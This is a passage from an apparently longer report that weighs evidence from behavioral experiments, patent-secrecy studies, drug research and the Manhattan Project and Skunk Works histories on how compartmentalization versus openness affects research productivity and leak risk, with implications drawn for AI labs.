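People can interact intermittently rather than constantly or never. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three a map of 25 cities and asked each person to find the shortest route through all of them. Everyone had 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds each. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes on every attempt after the first. In others, they saw them on every third attempt or never.

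| Contact | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes the group tried |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

The small gap between groups with occasional contact and groups with none could easily be due to chance. But the average route in groups with occasional contact was better than in groups with none and about as good as in groups with constant contact. Occasional contact therefore gave groups the main benefits of both arrangements. Even the person with the best route improved after seeing the others' routes, apparently by borrowing good stretches from routes that were worse overall.

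The advantage disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues let people save their best route and reload it. All three kinds of group then found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials, because people stayed close to their saved routes. AI labs save nearly everything, including code, settings and the results of old runs, so they may not get much from breaks unless some researchers deliberately start from scratch.

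Breaks in contact also do little for security. By the fourth attempt, everyone with occasional contact had seen everyone else's route. If the routes had been secrets, a spy in a group with occasional contact would have waited less than two minutes longer to see them all than a spy in a group with constant contact.

### A programming contest with open and closed code

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions. The task, which came from Harvard Medical School, was to write a fast and accurate program for analyzing gene sequences. The researchers randomly divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups with similar skills. In one group, all code stayed private until the end. In another, anyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The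 third group kept code private for a week and then opened it.

| Result | Private throughout | Private for one week | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort and variety, as the network theorists would expect, but it also produced the best program with less than a third of the submissions. Of the 33 people who submitted code in the open group, 30 read other people's programs, opening about 34 each. People in the open group abandoned weak approaches quickly, while those in the private group kept working on theirs because they couldn't see anything better.

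People in the private group could still see each other's scores and ranks, so they knew that someone had a better method but not what it was. Strict compartments can hide even the fact that a better method exists, and a team that thinks it has the best method in the company has less reason to look for another.

This contest is probably the closest of these experiments to AI research, because skilled people improved code over many attempts and a computer scored each one. But Boudreau and Lakhani had only one group of each kind, so one clever early submission could have raised scores across the whole open group. They caution that openness may not produce higher scores in other settings. The prizes also differed, with half the money in the open group going to people whose code the winners said they had used, so the contest tested a combination of openness and shared credit.

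The drop in effort may be smaller in a company, where employees are paid whether or not a colleague reuses their work. The drop could still matter if promotions depend on being first. A researcher who expects others to finish her idea before she does might keep it off the shared system until it works.

### Curtains around a production line

Ethan Bernstein, who also worked on the route experiment, tested a different kind of privacy at a huge mobile phone factory in southern China (*The Transparency Paradox*, 2012). Managers could see every worker on the factory floor. Students who took jobs there for the study found that workers had invented faster ways of assembling phones but used the official method whenever a manager came near.

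Bernstein had planned to make the work even more visible, but he changed his mind after a worker remarked that her line would be much more productive with curtains around it. He had curtains put around two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, and compared them with 28 other line-shifts for five months. Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, or about 11%, while the other lines stayed at about 218.

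Workers behind the curtains swapped jobs to clear bottlenecks, tried out ideas before having to defend them, and wasted less time trying to look obedient. They also became more open with each other, putting their true running total on screens inside the curtain while the whiteboard outside displayed smoothed figures for visitors.

This experiment offers little support for compartments because it tested nearly the reverse. Most compartments keep colleagues out and let senior managers in. The curtains stopped managers from watching, but everyone on the team could still see each other's work. Managers could still enter, and the factory's computers showed them the real output.

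The result is more relevant to monitoring. If Anthropic has AI systems search its records for suspicious behavior, as it plans to, researchers who feel watched might become less willing to try strange ideas. The effect would probably be weaker than in the factory, because a lab pays its researchers to experiment, while the factory expected its workers to follow a chart. Workers also used the curtains to depart from official procedures. Output figures can't capture the risk of doing so, which is acceptable if the worst result is a faulty device but much less so if the procedure prevents an accident.

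### Facts to combine and ideas to protect

The experiments support sharing more in some cases and less in others because research involves two different activities. One is combining known facts to reach an answer, such as which candidate to choose, and each missing fact makes a mistake more likely. The other is searching for a new method, where sharing early can lead everyone to the same one.

A lab could share failures immediately and early successes more slowly, whereas need-to-know rules tend to hold back both. If one team learns that a batch of garbled text ruins training runs, telling everyone will save time and leave them free to try different methods. But if ten researchers are each looking for a better training method and one has a modest success on the second day, the lab might do better to keep it quiet for a few weeks so that the other nine don't drop their own ideas.

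Separation can produce variety only if more than one group works on the same problem. The Defense Department tells senior officials to prevent its secret programs from duplicating each other, and the compartments in RAND's scheme divide work by topic. Either arrangement may leave only one team working on each problem. If that team's 50 members share everything among themselves, they can all settle on the same mediocre method, just as an open lab would. The organization then loses outside knowledge without gaining a second approach. To get the variety that Brackbill and Centola measured, it would have to fund two teams on the same problem and compare their results later.

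### How much this says about years of secret research

Most of these tasks were short, and participants lost little by failing. The routes took at most 14 minutes, and the data scientists could earn no more than $10. Someone who has spent a year on a method, and whose reputation depends on it, probably won't drop it after one look at a leaderboard. The experiments may therefore overstate how quickly openness makes everyone think alike.

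These experiments probably also understate what people lose when they can't see other projects. In the network experiments and the contest, everyone was working on the same problem and knew what a good answer would look like. In a real lab, a useful result may come from a project with a different goal, and the person who needs it may not know it exists. Experimenters can hide a fact they already know is useful, but they would find it much harder to design a test around a connection nobody has thought of.

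Both compartments and openness could do more harm the longer they last. If a compartment hides an idea in its first year, the lab may also lose the ideas that would have built on it, and an open lab that settles on the wrong approach may spend years refining it. The longest of these experiments, in the factory, lasted only five months, which is too short to show which harm grows faster.

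## Statistical studies of secrecy in invention and drug research

Patent records cover decades, so economists can use them to look for losses from secrecy that build up too slowly for a two-week contest or a five-month factory trial to detect. Patents cite closely related earlier inventions, and the number of citations an invention receives is a rough measure of how much later work it led to. These counts are most useful when a war, a law or a commercial race closed off some knowledge and left similar knowledge open.

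### Eleven thousand secret patent applications

In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defense. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the secrecy orders that followed. Patent examiners sent defense-related applications to reviewers from the military and three other war agencies. If any agency recommended secrecy, the office stopped examining the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. Inventors who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. They could offer the invention to the government, but they couldn't appeal the order.

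One cautious reviewer could therefore impose secrecy, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. By June 1945, the office had issued 11,182 orders, or about one for every 25 applications. In November, it canceled nearly all of them at once.

Reviewers picked out important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Secret patents eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross instead compared inventions kept secret for different lengths of time, which varied because the orders ended together. An application from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one from 1945 might stay hidden for a few months. If secrecy reduces later work, the 1940 inventions should have done worse than the 1945 ones, when each is compared with similar patents from its own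 year.

Longer secrecy seems to have lowered an invention's chance of leading to further work by about 13 percentage points, but only among companies and people without contracts from the government's wartime research office. In that group, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 points less likely ever to be cited than patents that reviewers had considered and left open, while secret patents filed in 1945 were about 6.4 points more likely to be cited.

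This estimate would be wrong if the reviewers had become more selective during the war, since the later secret patents would then have covered better inventions. Gross found little sign of this. The share of reviewed applications that the reviewers made secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945, which suggests that their standards may have loosened.

Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. After that, the gap faded as other inventors started building on the earlier inventions. Secrecy had no detectable effect on whether a patent became heavily cited, so it may have mattered most for modest inventions that few people would have noticed anyway.

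Gross found that secrecy had no effect on the wartime research office's contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. The obvious explanation is that the people best placed to use the inventions could still learn about them, much as a well-chosen access list lets the right colleagues into a compartment. But the contractors also had a government customer, which gave them a reason to continue the work whether or not anyone else knew about it.

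### Companies that changed fields

Secrecy orders also affected what companies chose to work on. A company was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent anything in a field from 1946 to 1950 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of its wartime applications in that field that became secret. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the drop was 6.7 points. The effects lasted until at least 1960, long after most of the orders had ended.

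Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research instead, because small companies reacted more strongly, even though large companies usually find it easier to rely on trade secrets. Researchers at an AI lab might similarly avoid topics that managers tend to restrict, but they would have less reason to, because they are paid either way, while a company under a secrecy order could lose its whole market.

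Product catalogs from Du Pont, then the largest US chemical manufacturer, suggest that secrecy orders kept some inventions off the market. Gross searched the catalogs for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

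### Did the secrets stay secret?

Gross also traced 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents. "Radar", for example, first appeared in the title of a patent filed in March 1942. Before 1945, words from secret patents followed the same trend as words from open ones, both in the text of other patents and in millions of scanned books. In 1945, use of the words from secret patents suddenly rose, and it stayed higher for at least a decade.

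This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print, though the secrecy orders weren't the only cause, because the government was also classifying its own research. It doesn't rule out espionage, since spies don't publish what they steal. The Manhattan Project is an example, although Gross left out its patents, which mostly stayed secret after 1945. Klaus Fuchs gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while it was still unpublished.

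### Secret patents in peacetime

Gross couldn't see what happened while the orders were in force, because patents didn't list citations until 1947. The Second World War was also an unusual time for invention. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied a quieter period. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can still make a patent application secret for a year at a time and renew the order as often as it likes. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under these orders.

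Nobody can cite an invention they don't know about, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues looked at the older patents that each secret invention had built on. Suppose an inventor patents an antenna in 1980 and another improves it in 1985. If the government keeps the improvement secret, engineers can't learn from it, and fewer of them may continue to develop that kind of antenna. The 1980 patent should then receive fewer citations than a similar patent whose improvement was public.

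The researchers matched older patents of each kind by technology, year and whether the owner was American. They also required the two patents in each pair to have the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order, so that they looked equally promising. The main comparison used orders that lasted more than three years.

| Average citations received | Older patent with a secret improvement | Older patent with a public improvement |
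|---|---|---|
| Before the secrecy order | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| While the order was in force | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| In the five years afterward | 1.34 | 2.51 |

After adjusting for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate that secrecy reduced later inventions by 41% while it lasted. Their estimate is 29% with a statistical model designed for counts. The last row of the table, calculated by subtracting their cumulative figures, shows no sign that inventors caught up after the secrecy ended.

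Orders that lasted less than a year served as a check. Patents usually took about two years to be approved and stayed unpublished until then, so a short order hid only what would have been hidden anyway. As expected, these orders had no measurable effect. The results also held when the researchers counted later patents with similar text instead of citations.

Citations from defense contractors fell by about 27% of their average, and those from everyone else by about 72%. Contractors may have kept inventing but stopped patenting, or their own follow-on inventions may have become secret too, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the drop should then have been concentrated among them. The pattern fits the wartime result for contractors. People inside the defense world may hear about secret work in other ways, while people outside it do not know there is anything to ask about.

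Neither patent study fully isolates the effect of secrecy. An inventor under a secrecy order can't get a patent and usually can't sell or license the invention, so some later work may have disappeared because there was no longer a business to support it. An AI lab that compartmentalizes a method, by contrast, can still use it in its products.

### Scientists and genes behind barriers

The First World War cut many scientists off from colleagues abroad, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies prolonged the separation after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this break to study how access to the best research affects scientific output. Scientists who cite leading work are more likely to write influential papers, but this alone doesn't show that access helps them. The researchers explain on an LSE blog that the most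 productive scientists may simply cite one another, as the physicists who developed quantum theory did in the 1920s.

The war disrupted some scientists' reading much more than others'. A British chemist who relied on German papers lost access to them, while one who relied on British papers did not. Iaria and colleagues compared how the output of the two groups changed. Scientists who had relied on foreign work introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents.

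Iaria and colleagues found that when the war cut scientists off from research, productivity fell twice as much for those who had relied on the top 1% of it as for those who had relied on the top 3%. This is a problem for compartments, because a lab will usually restrict its best results first. But the war also stopped visits, letters and joint projects, so the decline was not due only to unread papers.

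Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined a much milder barrier. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human DNA. Celera held intellectual property rights over the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and made them free to use.

Those genes led to 20% to 30% less research and product development than other genes, and the gap persisted after they became free to use. Celera's rights restricted how people could use its data but did not keep the genes secret, as a compartment would. The result suggests that people may switch to other work even when they can see an obstacle and negotiate over it. Dr. Chen, in RAND's imaginary company, might likewise drop a question about ALPINE's recipe if getting an answer took several weeks and another question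 was easier to pursue.

### Drug companies that let scientists publish

AZT, the first drug approved for HIV, spent years unnoticed in a company's collection of compounds. A publicly funded researcher had made it in the early 1960s as a possible cancer treatment. Cockburn and Henderson (2001) report in *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* that AZT's value became clear only when the drug company Burroughs Wellcome sent it, with about a dozen other candidates, for a test developed at the US National Institutes of Health.

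Economists have studied whether drug companies with more contacts outside the company discover more drugs. For *Measuring Competence?* (1994), Henderson and Cockburn obtained internal records of individual research programs from ten major drug companies. They separated a company's skill in particular fields from its ability to bring knowledge together, and found that the two explained a significant part of the differences in research productivity between companies.

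One of their measures, based on interviews about promotion, rated how far a company promoted scientists for their reputation among scientists elsewhere, which they could earn mainly by publishing. In *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson (1998) added a measure of outside ties, based on how often company scientists wrote papers with publicly funded researchers. In a draft from the previous year, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, they judged success by the number of important patents per dollar of research.

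Stronger ties to universities were associated with up to 30% higher productivity, but Cockburn and Henderson were reluctant to put much weight on this figure. Companies with close ties also tended to employ more star scientists and to have other good management habits that are hard to measure. Talented scientists may choose companies that let them publish, in which case their talent could explain both the papers and the drugs. Success could also lead to more papers, since a company that discovers more has more to write about.

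If publishing does help, it may do so mainly by letting managers evaluate scientists better, rather than by sharing knowledge. Managers often can't tell whether a specialist's work is good, and Cockburn and Henderson suggest that judging scientists by their reputation outside the company helps solve this problem. A company that stopped publication would lose those outside judgments. Strict compartments could also remove most judgments from inside the company, because only a few colleagues would be allowed to read a researcher's work.

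The benefits of outside ties probably also depend on how a company does research. Until the 1970s, drug companies mostly tested thousands of compounds on animals to see what worked, a method that made little direct use of new academic science. Once they began to design tests around particular molecules in the body, they needed the latest academic findings quickly. AI labs may now have less need for outside findings, since many of the most useful ones are inside the labs.

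### From rival organizations to colleagues

Nearly all of this evidence concerns secrecy between organizations. A drug company can let its scientists publish with universities and still stop its project teams from sharing information with each other. None of the estimates above measures the share of research that a lab would lose by introducing compartments.

Only one of the studies looks at knowledge moving between projects within a company. Henderson and Cockburn, in *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, found that large drug companies' research benefited partly from being able to use knowledge from one program in another. This supports the case against project silos, but the study didn't compare companies that had open records with companies that had closed ones. It also found that much of the apparent difference between companies came from their mix of projects, which is another reason for caution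 about the 30% figure.

The patent studies are good evidence that hiding useful knowledge does some harm. Gross's study and the one by de Rassenfosse and colleagues used different methods and covered periods about 40 years apart, yet both found that inventors made less use of ideas they couldn't see. The delays were long enough to matter in AI, where a method may be valuable for only a few months or years.

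The loss inside a lab could be smaller than the loss between companies. A lab's managers know about several projects and can introduce people who should talk, and the lab can open a compartment as soon as it becomes a nuisance. The contractors in both patent studies suffered less than outsiders, perhaps because they had this kind of access.

But the loss could also be larger. Colleagues share code, data and goals, so they can often use a result the day they hear about it, while a competitor would have to rebuild it first. Gross found that wartime secrecy had no effect on how often inventors' later patents cited their own earlier ones, presumably because the inventors already knew what they had invented. Compartments could prevent this kind of follow-on work when it would have come from another team in the same company.

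A company that hides an invention from its rivals may benefit even if the public doesn't, because most of the lost follow-on inventions would have been the rivals'. If it hides the invention from its own staff, it loses follow-on inventions of its own.

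## Secret programs that delivered: the Manhattan Project and Skunk Works

The patent studies found that inventors do less with ideas they can't see, but secrecy doesn't make invention impossible. The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret, about three years after the Army took over the work, and Lockheed's Skunk Works secretly developed some of the fastest and stealthiest aircraft in the world. Neither program can be compared with an open equivalent, so their histories can't show how much secrecy slowed them, but they do show where the managers put barriers and where they decided to do without them.

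### Groves's rule for the bomb project

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium; reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium; and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

Groves insisted on a strict version of need-to-know, which Quist describes in *Security Classification of Information*, a guide for people who classify US nuclear documents. Staff could have only the information their jobs required, so an engineer who needed one figure from a report would get the figure but not the report. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Borpujari (2021) notes that many workers learned the purpose of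 their work from President Truman's radio announcement about Hiroshima.

Groves compartmentalized the project to keep his scientists on task as well as to guard against spies. He testified in 1954 that if he had brought the heads of his laboratories into the whole project, "they would never do their own job", because they would keep drifting toward other interesting problems. An open research culture relies on this curiosity to bring ideas together, but Groves had a deadline and thought he already knew which problems his scientists should solve.

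Civilian scientists had adopted such compartments before the Army did, in 1940 at the National Defense Research Committee, which organized weapons research before the Manhattan Project existed. The committee's secretary later judged that such rigid compartments had been unnecessary, but thought they had probably made the armed services more willing to trust the scientists with secrets. Compartments can therefore increase sharing between organizations, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a count of leaks. A drug company, similarly, might show a partner its compounds only if the partner promises to keep them within one team.

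### Open talks inside Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, wanted his scientists to talk freely with each other. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) reports that he argued for this on grounds of "effectiveness, morale and security". The physicist Victor Weisskopf, who worked at Los Alamos, said Oppenheimer understood that people had to know the whole problem to be creative.

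In May 1943, the physicist Hans Bethe proposed regular colloquia for the whole staff, and the laboratory's governing board agreed. At the first one, Oppenheimer reviewed the entire program, and Groves told him he found this disturbing. They compromised by limiting the talks to staff who had science degrees and whom colleagues had vouched for. This excluded most technicians. The compromise also restricted discussion of the other sites. The physicist Edward Teller complained that this restriction was contrary to the spirit of the talks, which were partly meant to encourage new ideas.

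Groves could accept this much openness inside Los Alamos because the laboratory was so isolated that it was, in effect, one large compartment. It could get information from other sites when needed, but could not send any out without his approval.

It is hard to tell how much the talks helped the physics. David Hawkins, a philosopher who worked at the laboratory, thought they gave people a sense of common effort more than they informed them, and Groves said much the same. Thorpe and Shapin rely on what participants said after the bomb had worked, because Los Alamos banned personal journals and none seem to have survived. The happy memories also come mostly from physicists, one of whom, Isidor Rabi, warned a colleague that others hadn't shared their exaltation.

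As Los Alamos grew and its groups specialized, people lost track of each other's work even though they were free to discuss it. By January 1944, a committee that the laboratory had set up to coordinate with other sites was spending time on communication within Los Alamos itself.

Los Alamos also couldn't have built a bomb without the uranium and plutonium from Oak Ridge and Hanford, where workers knew far less about the project. Thorpe and Shapin report that the historian Thomas Hughes gives much of the credit to Army engineers and industrial companies with experience of huge projects. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, similarly notes that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical parts. Enriching uranium took years of construction and careful operation, and a worker could watch a dial without knowing what the machine produced. Groves's rule suited this work much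 better than designing the bomb, which required people who could combine results from several fields.

### Szilard's complaint and the Oak Ridge plant

The physicist Leo Szilard complained that compartments had delayed the bomb. He had been one of the first to urge fellow physicists to hide fission research from Nazi Germany, but he objected to hiding it from colleagues.

Szilard's complaint was also partly about who should be in charge. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled that James Conant, one of the leaders of wartime science, had warned him that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project. Groves distrusted Szilard. When security officials recommended ending their surveillance of him in June 1943, Groves had them continue "despite the barrenness of the results", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Energy Department.

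But others agreed that secrecy had slowed the work. Quist writes that compartments caused a significant delay at least once. He also quotes a 1946 report on the country's wartime science, which concluded that secrecy "merely slowed down our own production". The report covered much more than the bomb and gives no figure for the time lost.

The best-known story about the dangers of Groves's rule comes from Y-12, a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Some of its uranium was dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium atoms, so a dangerous chain reaction can start with far less uranium in water than in dry metal. In his memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, the Los Alamos physicist Richard Feynman wrote that people at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a chain reaction could start with less in water.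 They thought they were safe because they would never have enough for a bomb in one place.

The chemist Harold Urey told a Senate committee in 1945 that the plant had learned of the problem only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. Quist doubts that the danger was real. J. M. Googin told him in 1988 that Y-12's staff had known about the risk and designed their equipment to account for it. According to Googin, the visitor suggested a larger safety margin, and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe anyway.

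Even if Googin was right, the best available advice on a potentially fatal hazard reached the plant by luck. Need-to-know should have allowed Y-12's staff this information, since they could hardly do their jobs safely without it. But neither side knew enough to see the need, because the people at Oak Ridge couldn't ask about a danger they hadn't heard of, and the people at Los Alamos who understood it didn't know how the plant handled its uranium.

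Compartments also limited dissent. In July 1945, Szilard circulated a petition about the use of the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the need-to-know rule restricted who could sign it, because many people on the project didn't know they were building a bomb. Groves held on to the petition until August, and it never reached Truman.

### How the Skunk Works began

In June 1943, the US Army asked Lockheed for a jet fighter to match the ones Germany was developing. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, a 33-year-old engineer, took people from other Lockheed projects and put them in a separate workshop with a nearly free hand. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* says they worked in a rented circus tent next to a factory that smelled terrible. Johnson told them not to discuss the work with anyone outside the group and to be careful how they answered the phone. One engineer answered it with "Skonk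 Works", the name of a foul-smelling brewery in a comic strip, and the nickname stuck.

Johnson's team had 23 engineers and 103 shop mechanics, according to *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*, a memorial essay by Rich, an engineer who worked for him. They finished the XP-80 prototype in 143 days, and it flew in January 1944. Accounts of the deadline differ. Rich says that Lockheed promised the aircraft in 90 days, but also that Johnson finished 37 days early, which would make the deadline 180 days. Lockheed says he finished seven days early, which would make it 150. The team was very fast whichever deadline is correct, though it had the advantage of designing the aircraft around an engine that a British company had already built.

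### The rules about people and access

Johnson later wrote 14 rules for running the Skunk Works, several of which concern who could take part in a project and what they could see. *Skunk Works Lessons Learned* (Nicolai, 1997) lists all 14 and gives Lockheed's reasons for them.

Johnson's third rule was to restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", to 10% to 25% of the normal number. A project with 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs of colleagues who might need to keep each other informed, while a project with 100 people has 4,950, so cutting the staff by 90% removes about 99% of the pairs. Nicolai explains the rule as a defense against bureaucracy and doesn't mention leaks.

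Johnson's fourteenth rule is to reward people for good work, regardless of how many staff they supervise. This supports his third rule, because a manager whose pay depends on team size has a good reason to keep adding people to the access list.

The thirteenth rule, the closest to a security rule, tells managers to control outsiders' access strictly. But Nicolai says they should do so even if nobody has asked for security, as a "cost avoidance measure". A visiting official might ask for a briefing, then a written report, and then a change to the design. Keeping the official out saves that work.

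Skunk Works let the customer inside the barrier as long as it sent very few people. The second rule required both sides to keep their project offices small. At the height of work on the F-117, the first stealth combat aircraft, the Skunk Works management team had 20 to 30 people and the main Air Force office was about the same size, so each Lockheed manager could have a single counterpart to call. The twelfth rule called for trust and daily contact between the two sides, which reduced the need for letters and formal reports.

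Johnson's fifth rule keeps reports to a minimum but requires a thorough record of important work. His sixth calls for a monthly review of costs, including the projected cost of finishing the job. The Air Force also held formal reviews of the F-117 every six weeks to three months. These reviews let the customer check progress often without a large staff of inspectors or constant paperwork.

Engineers also worked closely with the people who built the aircraft. The rules don't specify where engineers should sit, but the fourth requires a simple system for releasing and changing drawings, so that the shop can start early. Nicolai adds that manufacturing staff should influence the design every day from the beginning. Drilled holes, for example, are a major source of rejected parts. A mechanic who sees an early sketch can tell the engineer that a bracket has too many holes, and the engineer can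 redraw it that afternoon. If the mechanic first sees the bracket after formal approval, changing it takes much longer.

Managers on a program could see all its plans and schedules, and they met every week to review progress. Nicolai's account is good evidence that the people running a program had this access, but weaker evidence that thousands of workers did, because he doesn't say that every machinist had it too.

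### What the Skunk Works built

In 1955, the Skunk Works produced the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above 70,000 feet. According to Rich, Lockheed had a $20 million contract for 20 aircraft, built six more than planned and returned about $2 million. That works out to about $690,000 per aircraft, roughly 31% less than the expected $1 million.

Johnson's team then developed the Blackbird family, which could cruise at more than three times the speed of sound. The Skunk Works got the go-ahead for a dozen A-12 spy planes in January 1960. The A-12 first flew in 1962, a related interceptor followed in 1963, and the SR-71 flew in 1964. Johnson said that everything about these aircraft had to be invented, including their fuel, hydraulic fluid, wiring and paint. Among Skunk Works projects, the Blackbirds are the strongest evidence that secret teams can do more than refine what others have discovered.

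In the 1970s, the Skunk Works built Have Blue, a small aircraft, to test whether a new shape could hide it from radar. Nicolai says that at most 340 Lockheed employees worked on it directly. The workforce for the F-117, which followed, peaked at 2,500 during full-scale development and 4,000 during production, and another 1,200 people later supported the aircraft in service.

The customers kept these teams' basic specifications short, at 25 pages for Have Blue, 54 for the SR-71 and 62 for the F-117. Lockheed had to guarantee only the F-117's radar visibility, weapons accuracy and range. Everything else was a goal that engineers could trade away. Lockheed's engineers could therefore settle among themselves many questions that engineers on other programs would have sent to an outside office for approval.

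Nicolai doesn't give a total cost for the F-117, and Rich gives none for the Blackbirds. Their evidence that the Skunk Works was cheap rests heavily on the U-2. They have better evidence that it was fast, because the date of a first flight is hard to fake.

### A high wall with free talk inside

Oppenheimer and Johnson both ran groups that were tightly closed to outsiders but had relatively few internal barriers. If this explains their success, secrecy from outsiders may do little harm to invention as long as colleagues can still talk to each other. It might even help, because people can speak more freely when they know that everyone in the room is cleared.

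The arrangement protects secrets well only while the group is small. The lab with 20 secrets had an assumed leak rate of one person in 1,000 each year. At the same rate, the chance of at least one leak rises quickly with the size of the team:

| Team | People | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| XP-80 | 126 | 12% |
| Have Blue, at its peak | 340 | 29% |
| F-117 development, at its peak | 2,500 | 92% |
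| F-117 production, at its peak | 4,000 | 98% |

The assumed rate is probably too high for people with clearances, but even at a tenth of that rate, the production team would have had a 33% chance of a leak. If everyone on that team had known everything, secrecy would have depended on the loyalty of thousands of people. An AI lab with several thousand employees has the same problem if it keeps secrets from outsiders but shares them with all its staff.

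Groves's security officers listened to phone calls and read the mail, yet they "caught not one spy at Los Alamos", as Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, worked there from 1944. Outsiders could also guess the laboratory's purpose. Oppenheimer told the Senate in 1945 that a year earlier, practically every physicist in the country had known what Los Alamos was doing, because so many of their colleagues had gone to such a remote place.

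### Other reasons these programs worked

Both programs had other advantages that might explain their success just as well as the wall.

| Possible explanation | Manhattan Project | Skunk Works |
|---|---|---|
| Few people | No | Yes on the early projects, less so on the F-117 |
| Picked staff | Yes, at least among the scientists | Yes |
| Steady money | Yes | Yes, where the customer followed Johnson's rules |
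| One main customer | Yes | Yes, for most projects |
| Light oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Free talk inside | Mainly at Los Alamos | Yes, at least among managers |

The Manhattan Project shows that a secret program doesn't have to be small to succeed. The other possible reasons for success are much harder to separate, because the Manhattan Project and Skunk Works shared nearly all of them.

Selective hiring could explain much of Skunk Works' success. Nicolai says it isn't unusual for a few designers to each produce three times as many drawings as the average designer. If Johnson hired only people like that, a team a quarter of the normal size would do three-quarters of the normal work even if restricting access had no effect. Money also helped. Lockheed began the XP-80 about four months before it had a formal contract, and Johnson's eleventh rule was that funding must arrive on time. Waiting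 for funds may delay a team more than checking an access list.

Light oversight is the rival explanation for their success that I find most convincing, partly because people in both programs said they valued it. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled that when the Manhattan Project couldn't make a crucial part for enriching uranium, he saw no reason to tell his superior. "That was my problem to settle," he said. He admitted that nobody in his superior's position should have given him so much freedom, and that failure would have been "a terrible affair".

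Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, went further when the Secretary of the Air Force asked in 1950 about creating a similar organization to develop missiles. Quist reports that Nichols said it would be impossible in peacetime because it would lack the secrecy that was "essential to avoid interference". Nicolai gives a similar reason for keeping visitors out of the Skunk Works. In Ethan Bernstein's factory experiment, too, output rose when curtains kept managers from watching, although the workers had nothing to hide from a competitor.

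If this is right, secrecy helped these programs mostly by limiting the power of people who could have interfered with them. Some of that interference would have been useless, but some might have caught a mistake. Gaining speed this way partly shifts risk onto the people a failure would harm. An organization could try to get the same benefit without secrecy by requiring fewer reports from a team while still giving safety reviewers access to the work.

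Other companies' attempts to copy Johnson also suggest that secrecy alone wasn't enough. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* says he complained that he had explained his method many times and people seldom followed it. It also says competitors found it hard to replicate his small teams and hostility to bureaucracy. Any contractor can restrict access, but it is harder to recruit exceptional designers, and harder still to persuade a government customer to send 25 people instead of 250. Nicolai says the rules don't work unless the customer agrees to them.

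### The programs nobody hears about

The Manhattan Project and the Skunk Works became famous because they succeeded, so they provide very little evidence of how often secret programs succeed. Successful secret aircraft are eventually shown to the public, but failed ones may stay classified. The Navy's A-12 Avenger II, a stealth bomber unrelated to Johnson's A-12, is unusual among failed secret programs because its collapse became public.

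The Skunk Works could also drop its own weak projects. Rich says Johnson returned several development contracts to the Pentagon after early work suggested the aircraft wouldn't be effective. This was honest and probably saved the government a lot of money, but it also meant some bad ideas were abandoned before they could become well-known failures. Most of Johnson's technical reports were still classified when Rich wrote.

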